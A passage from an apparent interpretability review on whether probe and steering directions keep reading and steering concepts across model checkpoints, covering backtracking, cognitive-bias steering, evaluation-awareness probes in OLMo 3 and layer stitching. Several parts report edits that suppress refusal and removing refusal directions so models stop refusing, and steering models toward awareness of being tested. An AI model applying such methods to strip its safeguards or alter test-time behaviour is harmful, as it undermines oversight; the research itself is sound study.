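Billa then tested 24 concepts in five models. Each concept had two possible answers, such as Europe or Asia. The rank correlation between a concept's best logit-lens accuracy and its strongest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. The correlation is this high partly because some concepts scored about zero on both measures. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, it was about 0.5 in Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three models.

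These tests used single models, so they don't show whether further training moves concepts from one regime to another. But the account suggests how a concept could remain readable after steering fails. If the concept became aligned with the output at layer 20 in the source but only at layer 23 in the target, a direction from layer 21 would no longer steer the target, while a probe at that layer would still work. Comparing the logit lens in both checkpoints would reveal this without any training.

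However, steering can work even when the logit lens fails. The lens skips the layers between the point where the vector is added and the output, while steering acts through those layers. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examines function vectors, which make a model carry out a task such as giving the opposite of a word. These vectors can steer with more than 90% accuracy even though the logit lens decodes them into incoherent lists of words.

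The truth directions that Du and colleagues tested are probably another exception. They changed Llama-3.1-8B's answers from layers 8 to 12 of 32, where Billa recovered nothing for any task with the logit lens. Billa didn't test truth labels, but the three regimes predict steering toward a particular next word more reliably than they predict steering in general.

### Compensation and redundant copies

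Later layers may cancel the effect of steering, or the model may keep a second copy of the concept that steering doesn't change. For example, if the output depends equally on a copy at the end of the statement and another at the end of the prompt, changing only one has half the effect of changing both.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by subtracting the unsteered activations from the steered ones at each later layer. A push persists in the residual stream unless a later layer writes something that opposes it, so a difference that shrinks along the concept's direction points to compensation. If the difference persists and the output changes only when both copies receive a push, the model is using redundant copies. If the readout has moved, one push along the native direction would be enough to change the output.

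Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied a related problem. They built steering into the weights of five instruction-tuned models and then trained the models further. For one of their edits, they computed a direction d, with length 1, between prompts with and without an instruction to answer briefly. They then replaced matrices W that write to the residual stream with

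W′ = W + a·ddᵀW,

which makes each matrix write 1 + a times as much along d as before. They chose a separately for different layers, so as to shorten the answers without much effect on unrelated text.

The researchers then continued training all the weights, using either SFT on general instruction data or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model of human preferences supplies the reward. The table gives the average length, in tokens, of answers to 300 requests for a very brief summary.

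| Model | Before the edit | After the edit | Edit, then SFT | Edit, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |

After SFT, the three Llama models still gave short answers, but SOLAR's answers were as long as before the edit. Qwen's answers regained 71% of the lost length, although this was only about ten tokens.

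Training hadn't removed the edit from the weights. If E is the change that the edit made and U the change that further training made, the share of the edit that training reversed is

−⟨U, E⟩ / ‖E‖²,

where ⟨U, E⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. This share is 1 if training exactly subtracts the edit and 0 if the two changes are perpendicular. It averaged 0.04% in the brevity runs with SFT and was at most 0.79% in any run.

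Glass and colleagues conclude that the models developed other pathways around the edit, but they didn't trace those pathways. They hypothesize that steering again along the same direction would no longer work. They didn't test this, or whether anything could still be read along that direction.

Other explanations are possible. The edit only multiplies what a matrix already writes along d, so if further training makes the model write less along d, the edit adds less even if it is intact. The readout could also have changed. The researchers can't rule this out, because they measured the reversal only in matrices that write to the residual stream.

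The SFT results for brevity also lack a control, because Glass and colleagues didn't report how SFT changed the length of unedited models' answers. If SFT made SOLAR's answers much longer in general, the edit might still have been shortening them.

Before RLHF, the edit shortened answers by an average of 47 tokens, from 108 to 61. After RLHF, edited models averaged 59 tokens and unedited models averaged 96, so the edit accounted for a difference of about 37 tokens, or 77% of its original effect. The edited models' average alone would not reveal this decline, because RLHF also shortened the unedited models' answers.

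The study has better controls for the edits that suppressed refusal. These edits lost 69% of their effect on average after SFT, although they remained almost intact in the weights. The study is therefore good evidence that a behavior can return while an edit against it remains, but much weaker evidence that compensation or redundant copies are the reason.

### A push that is too small

Activations that grow during further training weaken a push of fixed length, because layers normalize their input, roughly by dividing it by its length. The effect of a small push is approximately proportional to

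a / ‖h‖,

where a is the length of the push and ‖h‖ the length of the activation. If typical activations grow from 10 to 40, steering keeps only a quarter of its effect. The native direction weakens too, and both directions recover if the push becomes four times as long.

The KL divergence on unrelated text falls with the square of this ratio, in this example to one sixteenth. A KL divergence near zero therefore suggests that the push is too small, but it can also occur if the readout ignores that direction.

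Random directions can help decide between these explanations. If the divergence caused by random pushes of the same length has fallen about as much since the source checkpoint as the divergence caused by the old direction, the new scale is probably the cause. If random pushes are as disruptive as before, the old direction itself has lost its influence.

### A probe that follows a correlate

The frozen probe may detect something that only correlates with the concept. For example, a truth probe might respond to how familiar a statement sounds. If the source model's judgments of truth depended partly on familiarity, the direction would work for both reading and steering in that model. Further training could make those judgments depend on better evidence, so that familiarity still separated most true statements from false ones but no longer affected the model's answers.

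A probe meant to read truth may instead read a correlate, such as familiarity. Testing it on unfamiliar truths and familiar falsehoods would show which one it reads. Another test is to erase the information the probe uses and check whether the model's behavior changes. If the probe reads only a correlate, the behavior should change little.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports such a test for a signal that marks a model's failures. A probe could read the signal, but steering along a fixed direction didn't correct the failures. LEACE removes a concept from activations so that linear probes can no longer detect it. Applying it to this signal damaged the model's performance, and the damage was specific to the direction. The signal was therefore more than a correlate, and was apparently entangled with the computation that the task required.

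However, removing part of a computation can damage a model even if adding more of that part would not improve it. So if erasing a direction damages the model, that is evidence that the direction is more than a correlate of the concept, but it doesn't show that the direction should be able to steer.

A probe may read a direction that affects a model's behavior even when the probe's scores correlate only weakly with that behavior. Heidari and colleagues compared how strongly their probe for evaluation awareness responded to each prompt with how clearly the model's answer mentioned being tested. The rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in all six models, and in four of them it was no higher than random directions could produce. Yet steering Qwen3-8B along the probe's direction raised the average score for how clearly its answers mentioned being tested by up to about 1.5 points on a scale from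 0 to 3.

### A long reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long trace before they answer, and the answer depends heavily on the text of the trace. If steering changes the activations but the trace still supports the original answer, the model may give that answer anyway.

Researchers can test for this by varying what happens to the trace during steering. *Beyond a Single Direction* reports that steering reversed refusal in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B in 39% of cases with the trace held fixed, 70% with the trace removed and 94% with a new trace that the model wrote under steering. The trace can thus greatly weaken steering, but steering can be very effective when it acts while the model writes the trace.

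### Cognitive biases in a distilled model

Liu and Sreedhar, in *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, found that steering worked in one model but failed in a closely related one. They assembled 470 questions that invite 11 kinds of reasoning error, such as ignoring base rates or judging two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. They call the tempting wrong answer the lure. They trained a linear probe on activations from just before the model starts to write, then added the probe's direction continuously at a constant strength.

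In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering worked well on three categories in which the model was vulnerable. The share of lure answers rose steadily from 31% at a strength of +5 to 69% at −5, a difference of 37.5 points, and none of the answers was incoherent. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering at four layers, including the one where the probe worked best, changed the share by at most 5 points and showed no consistent trend, although a linear probe could still detect the bias.

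The study's abstract doesn't specify whether the direction used in the distilled model was Llama's old vector or a new one. It refers to "its probe peak", the distilled model's own best layer for probing, and to applying the same protocol in both models, which suggests the direction was refitted.

If so, the study shows that a native direction failed to steer the distilled model, and an old direction might have failed for the same reason. If Liu and Sreedhar did carry over the old vector, they still didn't compare it with a native direction. Either way, the distilled and Instruct models were trained separately from the same base model, so the distilled model is not a later checkpoint of the Instruct model.

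A weak push remains a plausible explanation. Liu and Sreedhar also tried pushes confined to the final answer, without calibrating their strength. These had no clear effect on the answers. However, the KL divergence measured while the model processed the prompt was near zero, so the pushes may have been too weak to test steering.

That measurement applies only to the additional tests. But the main comparison across four layers also used a fixed scale, and the same scale can produce a much weaker push in another model or at another layer. Choosing scales that caused the same KL divergence in both models would have made the test fairer.

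The choice of direction may matter too, since a probe's direction often steers less strongly than the mean difference. If this gap is larger in the distilled model than in Llama, the same method would produce a worse steering vector for the distilled model, even if that model were no harder to steer.

The reasoning trace could also be responsible. Liu and Sreedhar found that a linear probe separates the classes better at some points in a trace than at others. A direction taken from just before the trace may therefore fit the activations poorly a few hundred tokens later.

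Tests of Qwen3-8B show that a change of format can have a similar effect without further training. The model has a switch that turns reasoning on or off, and directions from one mode did not transfer to the other, even though both modes use the same weights.

A lack of remaining bias is a less likely explanation for the failure to steer R1-Distill-Llama-8B. The model gave the lure answer to 25.5% of all the questions, compared with 33.2% for Llama, and it remained highly vulnerable to questions about base rates and conjunctions. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning version of OLMo 3 gave the lure answer only 0.4% of the time, so a failure to reduce its bias would be weak evidence that steering doesn't work.

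Steering can also work on R1-distilled models. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, used steering vectors to change specific reasoning behaviors in these models. Zhuang and colleagues also used steering to make a smaller R1-distilled model recheck its work less often.

Liu and Sreedhar conclude that a fixed probe direction that steers Llama can fail to give similar control over the distilled model, even when a probe can still read the bias. They don't rule out that calibrated pushes, pushes at several layers or nonlinear methods could work.

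### Evaluation awareness in OLMo 3

In their study of evaluation awareness, Heidari and colleagues tested reading and steering at successive checkpoints of one model line, OLMo 3. For each checkpoint, they computed a direction from 16 pairs of real-user and AI-evaluator prompts. They then tested whether this direction could distinguish ordinary chats from benchmark prompts, and whether steering toward the evaluator side made the model mention being tested. GPT-5.4 graded those mentions from 0 to 3.

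Reading followed a similar course in the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, but steering did not. The base checkpoints could already distinguish the two kinds of prompt, reading improved with SFT, and later stages changed it much less. In the 7B model, the strongest steering effect grew from each stage to the next. In the 32B model, it was largest at the base checkpoint, fell after SFT, changed little with DPO and partly recovered in the final reasoning checkpoint. The abstract's description of steering as growing at every stage is therefore true only of the 7B model.

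Between the base and SFT checkpoints of the 32B model, reading improved while steering weakened. The share of unsteered answers that mentioned being tested also rose, from 0.9% to 3.4%. A model can therefore show a behavior more often on its own while responding less to steering toward it.

Smaller relative pushes are an unlikely cause of the steering failure, because Heidari and colleagues scaled each push to the typical length of the activations. A shift in which layers respond most to steering is more plausible. Heidari and colleagues found that these layers were scattered in the base models and confined to a narrower range after SFT. For the 32B model, they graded steered answers only for every second layer from 22 to 40, out of 64, so they could have missed the layer that responded most after SFT.

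The effects in the 32B model were also small, reaching about 0.2 points in the final checkpoint, compared with 0.7 in the 7B model. Such small differences may depend on the grading. When Heidari and colleagues graded unsteered answers with looser instructions, 57–67% of those from post-trained checkpoints scored above zero, compared with 3–6% under the stricter instructions. They graded the steered answers only with the stricter instructions. They also compared their directions with random ones for reading but not for steering.

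The study used a separate direction for each checkpoint, so it doesn't show how the base direction would have performed after SFT. It provides more evidence about the later stages, because their directions were almost the same as the SFT direction.

The lowest cosine with the native direction among these later checkpoints was 0.998. By the formula from the two-dimensional example, a direction with that cosine could lose half of its steering effect only if k were about −8. The output would have to respond about eight times as strongly to a push along the small perpendicular part as to an equal push along the native direction, and in the opposite direction. Between the base and SFT checkpoints of the 32B model, the cosine was 0.83, so a k of only −0.6 would be enough.

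## When steering works and reading fails

Adding a direction to the activations can also change the output even when the direction's scores are a poor indicator of whether the concept is present. In the best-documented example, a direction had no steering effect until the model was trained further.

### Backtracking in a distilled model

Reasoning models often backtrack, dropping one line of thought and trying another, typically with a sentence that begins "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this behavior in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B.

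The distilled model wrote reasoning traces for 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences that backtracked. Ward and colleagues then ran these traces through both the distilled model and the base model. To get a direction for each model, they subtracted its average activation across the traces from its average shortly before a backtracking sentence. The base model didn't need to backtrack itself, because the traces already contained the distilled model's backtracking.

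Steering worked best with directions taken from 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking sentence, usually near the start of the previous sentence. Directions taken from the backtracking sentence itself worked less well. The model has not yet written "Wait" at the earlier tokens, so the directions taken there may capture something that leads to backtracking rather than the word itself. Ward and colleagues also computed directions at all 32 layers, and those from around layer 10 steered best.

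Researchers added each layer-10 vector to each model. To measure backtracking, they counted how many of the words the model wrote were "wait" or "hmm". The base model's vector made the distilled model backtrack about as much as the distilled model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, or an angle of about 42°. If they steered equally well at the same length, k in the earlier formula would be about 0.4, and the part of the base vector perpendicular to the native one would also promote backtracking.

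A vector could produce these results simply by making the word "Wait" more likely. The researchers checked this with the logit lens, which measures how much each vector directly boosts "wait" and "but". The base model's layer-10 vector didn't boost them. Vectors from later layers did, but they steered less well. So the layer-10 vector doesn't boost those words directly, though it could still do so indirectly through the layers the logit lens skips.

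Ward and colleagues also compared the backtracking vector with random noise, the average activation, a scaled-up copy of each activation, and directions for deduction and for setting up the problem, two other parts of reasoning. It had a much larger effect than any of these. However, noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, apparently without making the text incoherent. *Reasoning finetuning repurposes latent representations*, their shorter account, describes the effect of noise as small.

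### Strong evidence on steering, weak evidence on reading

Ward and colleagues tested both vectors in both models at several strengths and found a clear difference between the models. This is good evidence that the same vector can steer one checkpoint and not another.

They provide much weaker evidence that the vector can't read backtracking. They projected activations from sample traces onto the base model's direction. High scores appeared throughout the traces, often with no backtracking nearby, and some backtracking occurred where the scores were low. They didn't report an AUC.

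Even a good probe could look bad in such an inspection because backtracking occurs in fewer than 2% of sentences. Suppose a probe flags 90% of backtracking sentences and 10% of the others, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.96 if its scores are normally distributed. Among 1,000 sentences, 20 of which backtrack, it would flag 18 correctly and 98 wrongly, so about 84% of its flags would be false.

Ward and colleagues also chose the layer and position for their steering effect, which favored steering over reading. A fairer reading test would score the direction 8 to 13 tokens before each possible backtracking sentence, in both models, and compare it with a refitted probe. The study shows that a direction gained a steering effect, and suggests that it reads poorly in the distilled model. Without a reading score for the base model, it doesn't show that further training caused the poor reading.

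*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), a study of hallucination, measured a similar gap within a single model. The direction that steered the model toward refusing had an AUC of only about 0.7 for telling fake items from real ones, while a separate detection direction had an AUC of 1.000. The mean differences in Gemma also steered well but had AUCs near 0.6. Together, these results show that a direction can steer a model without reading the concept well. At least four mechanisms could produce this.

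### Unrelated variation along the direction

In the source checkpoint of the earlier two-entry example, the class averages differ by (2, 0) and a push of length 1 along (1, 0) raises the output by 1. Suppose further training raises the standard deviation of the first entry from 1 to 10 and changes nothing else. The direction (1, 0) then gives

d′ = 2/10 = 0.2 and AUC = Φ(0.2/√2) = 0.56,

compared with 2 and 0.92 before. The readout is the same, so the push still raises the output by 1.

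However, the output now varies with the first entry too, so it hardly tracks the concept either. This can happen when the concept is a property of the text, such as truth, because the model can answer badly. It is a poor explanation when the label is the model's own behavior, as with backtracking. If the activations varied widely along a direction that drove the behavior, the behavior would vary with them, so the direction would predict it well.

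Unrelated variation can make a direction hard to read without disrupting the model's behavior if something else cancels that variation. Suppose the second entry contains the same unrelated variation as the first, and the output is the first entry minus the second. If the part of the first entry that doesn't cancel has a standard deviation of 1, the output separates the classes with an AUC of 0.92. Adding (1, 0) still raises the output by 1, while reading along that direction alone still gives an AUC of only 0.56.

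A refitted probe can also reach 0.92 by learning the concept's filter, (1, −1). The concept's pattern is (1, 0), and Ward and colleagues' mean difference is also a pattern.

*Reflection Steering* (2026) describes a similar direction, the raw mean difference between reflective and non-reflective steps, which also picks up reasoning activity common to both. Its method removes the part of this direction that overlaps with the average activation. We would expect a direction that partly tracks reasoning in general to produce high scores throughout a trace, like those Ward and colleagues saw.

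### One trigger among several

A behavior may have many possible causes, each of which is sufficient but rarely present. Suppose a model backtracks whenever at least one of ten independent signals is on, and each signal is on before 1% of sentences. The model then backtracks in

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%

of sentences. Any one signal is on in only about 10% of those cases. As a probe, it has an AUC of 0.55, but switching it on always makes the model backtrack.

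This version predicts many missed cases but no false alarms, whereas Ward and colleagues saw both. They suggest that the model adds several signals together. One high signal would then often fail to trigger backtracking because the others were low. This would also explain why their vector worked at moderate strengths but not at small ones, since a small push would rarely take the total over the threshold.

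Troitskii, Pal and colleagues found evidence of several signals in the same pair of models (*Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, 2025). They trained a crosscoder at layer 15, which breaks both models' activations into a shared set of features. From its 32,768 features, they selected the 50 that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it.

Each group included many features found in both models. The group that lowered the probability also contained a relatively large number found mainly in the distilled model, so further training seems to have added new influences on backtracking as well as using old ones. The selection always returns 100 features, so it doesn't show how many matter. But when the researchers steered with individual features, some made the model start over, express uncertainty or wrap up its answer.

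Testing several directions together would help confirm this mechanism. If it is right, a probe that combines them should predict backtracking much better than a probe that uses any one of them, and removing just one direction should leave most backtracking in place.

### A push outside the natural range

Steering can also produce activations that never occur on ordinary text. Suppose a neuron becomes active only when the first entry of the activation vector exceeds 5, and that entry normally stays between −2 and 2. The neuron stays inactive on ordinary text, so the first entry needn't predict the behavior that the neuron causes. Adding 8 to the entry would nevertheless activate the neuron every time.

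Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions, including ones based on mean differences, often move activations outside their natural distribution. The shift is harmless if later layers ignore it, but misleading if it activates a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer in a way the model normally wouldn't.

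Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. The simplest were extra neurons that computed

ReLU(u·x − b),

where x is the input to a later layer and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Liu and Chen set b higher than u·x ever reached on their test prompts. The neurons were therefore silent in normal use, but some interventions activated them. By switching the neurons off, the researchers could tell which interventions depended on them.

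Checking whether an altered activation resembled natural ones didn't reveal which successful interventions were misleading. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", the distance to the nearest natural activation identified them with an AUC of 0.21 to 0.46, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The misleading interventions were, if anything, closer to natural activations than the others.

A better test kept later neurons within the range they reach when the model gives the same answer without intervention, then measured how much of the effect disappeared. The test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of that range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their values was unusual.

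By this test, at most 0.8% of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on one grammar task, but only with a search method that wasn't allowed to use the directions carrying the genuine signal. Hidden pathways are therefore possible but don't seem common, at least on these simple tasks. Applying the test to the distilled model while steering it toward backtracking would show whether its later neurons stay in their usual ranges.

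### A new connection to an old direction

None of these mechanisms alone explains why the vector steers the distilled model but not the base model. The simplest explanation is that further training connected an existing direction to a new behavior.

This requires only a small change to the weights. Suppose a layer above the direction multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and training changes W to

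W′ = W + baᵀ,

where a and b are vectors. The layer's output gains an extra term, b(a·h), and adding v to h changes that term by b(a·v). If v has a positive product with a, and b promotes backtracking, then v now promotes backtracking as well. The activations below that layer are the same as before, so how well v reads them hasn't changed.

Rank-1 updates, each of which adds a product like baᵀ to a weight matrix, can have large effects. Ward, Riechers and Shai used them to give Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 73–90% of the reasoning performance that came from fine-tuning all the weights. This makes a new connection plausible, but it doesn't show that the Llama model acquired its backtracking this way.

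Training can also create a new connection alongside the other mechanisms. If it made an old direction one of ten inputs to a new behavior, the direction would steer that behavior in the new checkpoint but not in the old one. Reading it would predict the behavior poorly in both.

### Did training repurpose the direction?

Ward and colleagues interpret the direction as a concept that the base model already tracks and that the distilled model has learned to use for backtracking. They don't know what the concept is. They tested whether it was uncertainty, but the results were inconclusive.

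Similarity between the two directions alone doesn't establish this interpretation. Both models started from the same weights and processed the same traces, so they probably represented much of the text in the same way. The direction might reflect the style or position of sentences that tend to come before "Wait", which the base model could represent without tracking anything related to reconsidering an argument. But the steering effect shows that the distilled model responds to the direction, whatever it represents.

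Another possible explanation, suggested by the effect of random noise, is that disturbing the distilled model makes it backtrack, perhaps because its reasoning goes wrong and it then tries to correct itself. This can't easily account for the whole effect, since the backtracking vector induced much more backtracking than the comparison directions. Comparing them at strengths that cause the same KL divergence on unrelated text would show how much of the difference remains.

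The keyword count is also imperfect, but the error is too small to explain the result. GPT-4o classified 63% of the flagged sentences as backtracking without steering and 48% at the strongest setting in this check, while the share of backtracking sentences that the keywords caught hardly changed. If the number of flagged sentences tripled, backtracking as classified by GPT-4o would therefore have increased about 2.3 times. Ward and colleagues also judged flagged sentences themselves and counted about 83% as genuine backtracking.

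Relying on keywords is a greater problem for the claim that the base model never backtracks, because the model may backtrack using different words. In *From Emergence to Control*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found occasional self-reflection in a Qwen2.5 base model, including a solution step that began with "Reconsider". The model reflected in 0.6% of cases on its own, and in 18.6% when the prompt included a distilled model's reasoning up to the point where that model had reflected.

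Zhu and colleagues also steered base models with their own reflection vectors. In Qwen2.5-7B, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 44.8% to 56.8% and roughly doubled the length of the answers. This seems to conflict with the failure to steer Llama's base model, but the interventions differed. Instead of adding the same vector everywhere, Zhu and colleagues used

h + a·v(v·h),

which amplifies whatever the activation already has along v. They also measured accuracy and length in this test rather than how often the model reflected. So their result shows that the direction can affect a base model, but not that adding it makes a base model backtrack.

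*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found little support for repurposing as a general account of distillation. The researchers trained vectors that make base models produce the kinds of reasoning steps found in reasoning models. They let the base model write the answer, and wherever the reasoning model would have chosen a different next token, they identified the type of step from the reasoning model's activations and added the corresponding vector to the base model.

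The table shows how much of the gap in accuracy between the base and reasoning models this closed.

| Base model | Further training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |

The vectors recovered almost none of the gap in the pair of models that Ward and colleagues studied. Across all pairs, they recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation adds new ones. They acknowledge that the figures for distilled models could also be low because they failed to find the right vectors.

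These results are compatible with those of Ward and colleagues. Distillation could build a new mechanism for backtracking that takes a direction from the base model as one of its inputs. Adding that direction to the base model would not cause backtracking, because the rest of the mechanism would be missing. But distillation would then reuse much less of the base model than if the base model could already backtrack and needed training only on when to do so. Removing the direction from the distilled model would show how much its backtracking depends on that direction.

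The evidence of repurposing is better for a different behavior, declining to answer for lack of knowledge. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found directions in base Gemma 2 models that were active almost only on people, films, songs and cities the model could recall facts about, or only on ones it couldn't. In the 2-billion-parameter chat model, adding the direction for unknown entities made it decline to answer nearly all questions about such entities. Random directions from the same set served as a control.

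These pushes were about twice as long as typical activations, so they may have moved the model's activations outside their natural range. But removing the direction from the model's weights also greatly reduced its refusals, and that result doesn't depend on a large push. Here the direction could be used to read the concept in the base model and steer the chat model, and it accounted for much of the chat model's normal behavior, whereas the evidence for backtracking comes mainly from steering.

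### Carrying refusal directions backward

Researchers can also test a direction from a post-trained model in the base model, to see whether the base model already has what the behavior needs. In 2024, researchers studying refusal found that directions from chat models also separated harmful from harmless requests in the base models' activations. *Base LLMs refuse too*, a post from the same year, reports that such directions can also steer base models.

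The three base models in that post already refused about half of harmful requests, and adding refusal directions from the chat models made them refuse more. Removing the refusal direction almost eliminated refusals in the Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 base models. In these two, post-training seems to have strengthened an existing refusal mechanism.

Du and colleagues found that refusal directions from base Qwen and Gemma models had much weaker effects in the chat versions of the same models. Both results can be true because the effect depends on the product of the direction and the gradient of the model being steered, and steering a base model with a chat direction involves a different product from steering a chat model with a base direction. The results may also differ because the 2024 experiments adjusted the steering strength and Du and colleagues didn't.

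Some of these base models may have learned to refuse from text written by chat models. Readers of the post pointed out that Qwen2's training data included instruction examples and text generated by earlier Qwen models, and they suspected the same of Qwen 1.5. The results were less clear for LLaMA 1 7B, whose training data predates ChatGPT. Adding a refusal direction still made it refuse, but adding its own refusal direction often made it claim that it didn't understand the request, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop its refusals.

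## Finding where the change lies by exchanging layers and states

When an old direction fails to steer, the model may have changed or the direction may have been a poor choice. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by exchanging parts of the computation between two checkpoints and checking which part transfers the changed behavior, because this test does not use a direction.

### Model stitching and activation patching

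Model stitching runs a prompt through the first L layers of one checkpoint and passes the activations on to the remaining layers of another. If f stands for the layers up to L and r for the readout above them, a base and an SFT checkpoint give four combinations:

r_base(f_base(x)), r_base(f_SFT(x)), r_SFT(f_base(x)), r_SFT(f_SFT(x)).

The two models with matching labels are the unmodified checkpoints, and the other two are hybrids. If a hybrid answers like the checkpoint that supplied its upper layers, training changed the readout above L. If it answers like the checkpoint that supplied its lower layers, training changed the activations that the readout receives.

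Activation patching exchanges only some of the activations, or states. In its usual form, which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes, a single model processes a clean prompt and a corrupted one. The researcher then repeats the corrupted run with one state restored from the clean run. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, introduced a version that works between models. Both checkpoints can then receive the same prompt, while states from one (the donor) replace those of the other (the recipient). The share of the difference that this transfers is

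(patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient),

where each term is a score for the answers, such as d′. A share of 0 means that the exchange had no effect, and 1 means that the recipient now scores like the donor.

Patching every position at one layer is the same as stitching at that layer, as Laubrock points out, so the two methods aren't independent tests. Patching adds information when it is limited to some positions, such as the tokens of a text or the tokens of the question that follows it.

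Exchanging layers or states between two checkpoints can itself disturb the computation. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) controls for this in arithmetic problems by first inserting the other checkpoint's states for the same problem, then counting only the additional effect of inserting states from a problem with a different carried digit. In the controls Sharma and Trivedi (2026) used in *Representational Inertia*, noise as large as the difference between the checkpoints left the behavior unchanged, and states from an unrelated text produced gibberish. The effect of stitching therefore depended on the donor's states for that particular prompt.

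### Authorship judgments in six model families

Laubrock asked six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions, whether a human or an AI had written a German text. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 textbook summaries. Laubrock recorded each text's log-odds of the answer "KI" (AI) against "Mensch" (human), then calculated d′ from these scores.

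A general bias toward "human" doesn't affect d′, a measure from signal detection theory. Here a negative d′ means human texts tend to get higher AI scores than AI texts do. In 23 of 36 conditions, the models gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so d′ mostly describes how the models ranked the texts rather than how many they judged correctly.

The information needed to answer was available. Probes at the last prompt position, two thirds of the way up the models, had a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. Classifiers based on word frequencies did at least as well, so the probes may have relied largely on vocabulary and style. The models' own answers were often near or below chance. With the same prompt, post-training lowered the d′ of these answers in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 across the six families.

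Laubrock also trained probes on either the base or the final checkpoint and tested them on the other. On the tokens of the text, this lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. Many of these probes had the maximum score, so the test could not detect a small loss in them. On the chats, where scores were further below the maximum, the largest loss was 0.16, for probes with a d′ of 1.30 to 2.48. At the last position of the prompt, the average loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of each model's layers.

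So an authorship direction found on the text could probably still be read well after post-training, while one found at the answer position might not be. However, Laubrock standardized each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own means and standard deviations, so the probes weren't fully frozen.

### Early weights and late positions

Laubrock looked for the source of the decline in OLMo 2 and Apertus, where it occurred during SFT. These are the d′ values for the textbook summaries:

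| Lower layers | Upper layers | Apertus | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| SFT | SFT | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base (first 8 in Apertus, 16 in OLMo 2) | SFT | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| SFT (first 8 in Apertus, 6 in OLMo 2) | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

The hybrids resembled the checkpoint that supplied their lower layers, even when most of the 32 layers came from the other one. This suggests that post-training changed more than the last steps before the answer, because otherwise the hybrids would have resembled the checkpoint that supplied their upper layers.

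Laubrock then exchanged states at layer 16, either at the positions of the text or at those after it, which contain the question and the cue for the answer.

| Recipient | Unpatched | Donor's states on the text | Donor's states after the text | Donor's own d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus SFT | −0.04 | −0.11 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Apertus base | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.42 | −0.04 |
| OLMo 2 SFT | −0.50 | −0.61 to −0.44 | 0.04 | −0.12 |
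| OLMo 2 base | −0.12 | −0.17 to −0.05 | −0.61 | −0.50 |

The ranges for OLMo 2 cover all 12 layers at which Laubrock repeated the exchange. Exchanging the text states changed almost nothing, while exchanging the states after the text transferred the whole difference and sometimes more.

Stitching therefore points to early layers and patching to late positions. Both results can be right, because every layer processes every position. Suppose the states on a text contain both a valid sign of AI authorship and a misleading one. In the base model, an attention head at layer 5 copies the valid sign to the question. SFT changes only this head, so that it copies the misleading sign instead.

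The text states are then the same in both checkpoints, so probes on the text carry over perfectly and exchanging the text states has no effect. Stitching in the first eight layers transfers the difference because those layers include the altered head. By layer 16, the difference is in the question states, so exchanging those transfers it too. *Weight Patching* (2026) likewise distinguishes where information takes effect during a run, which activation patching shows, from where the responsible weights are.

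Whether the change to the head at layer 5 counts as a change of representation or of readout depends on where the direction is. For a direction on the text at layer 4, the readout includes that head, so the readout has changed. For a direction on the question at layer 16, the activations have changed but the readout has not.

The model may still be using the text at layer 16, even though exchanging the text's states there has no effect. Exchanging two nearly identical states has little or no effect, however much later layers depend on them. By layer 16, the positions after the text also contain information from the recipient's own text states in earlier layers.

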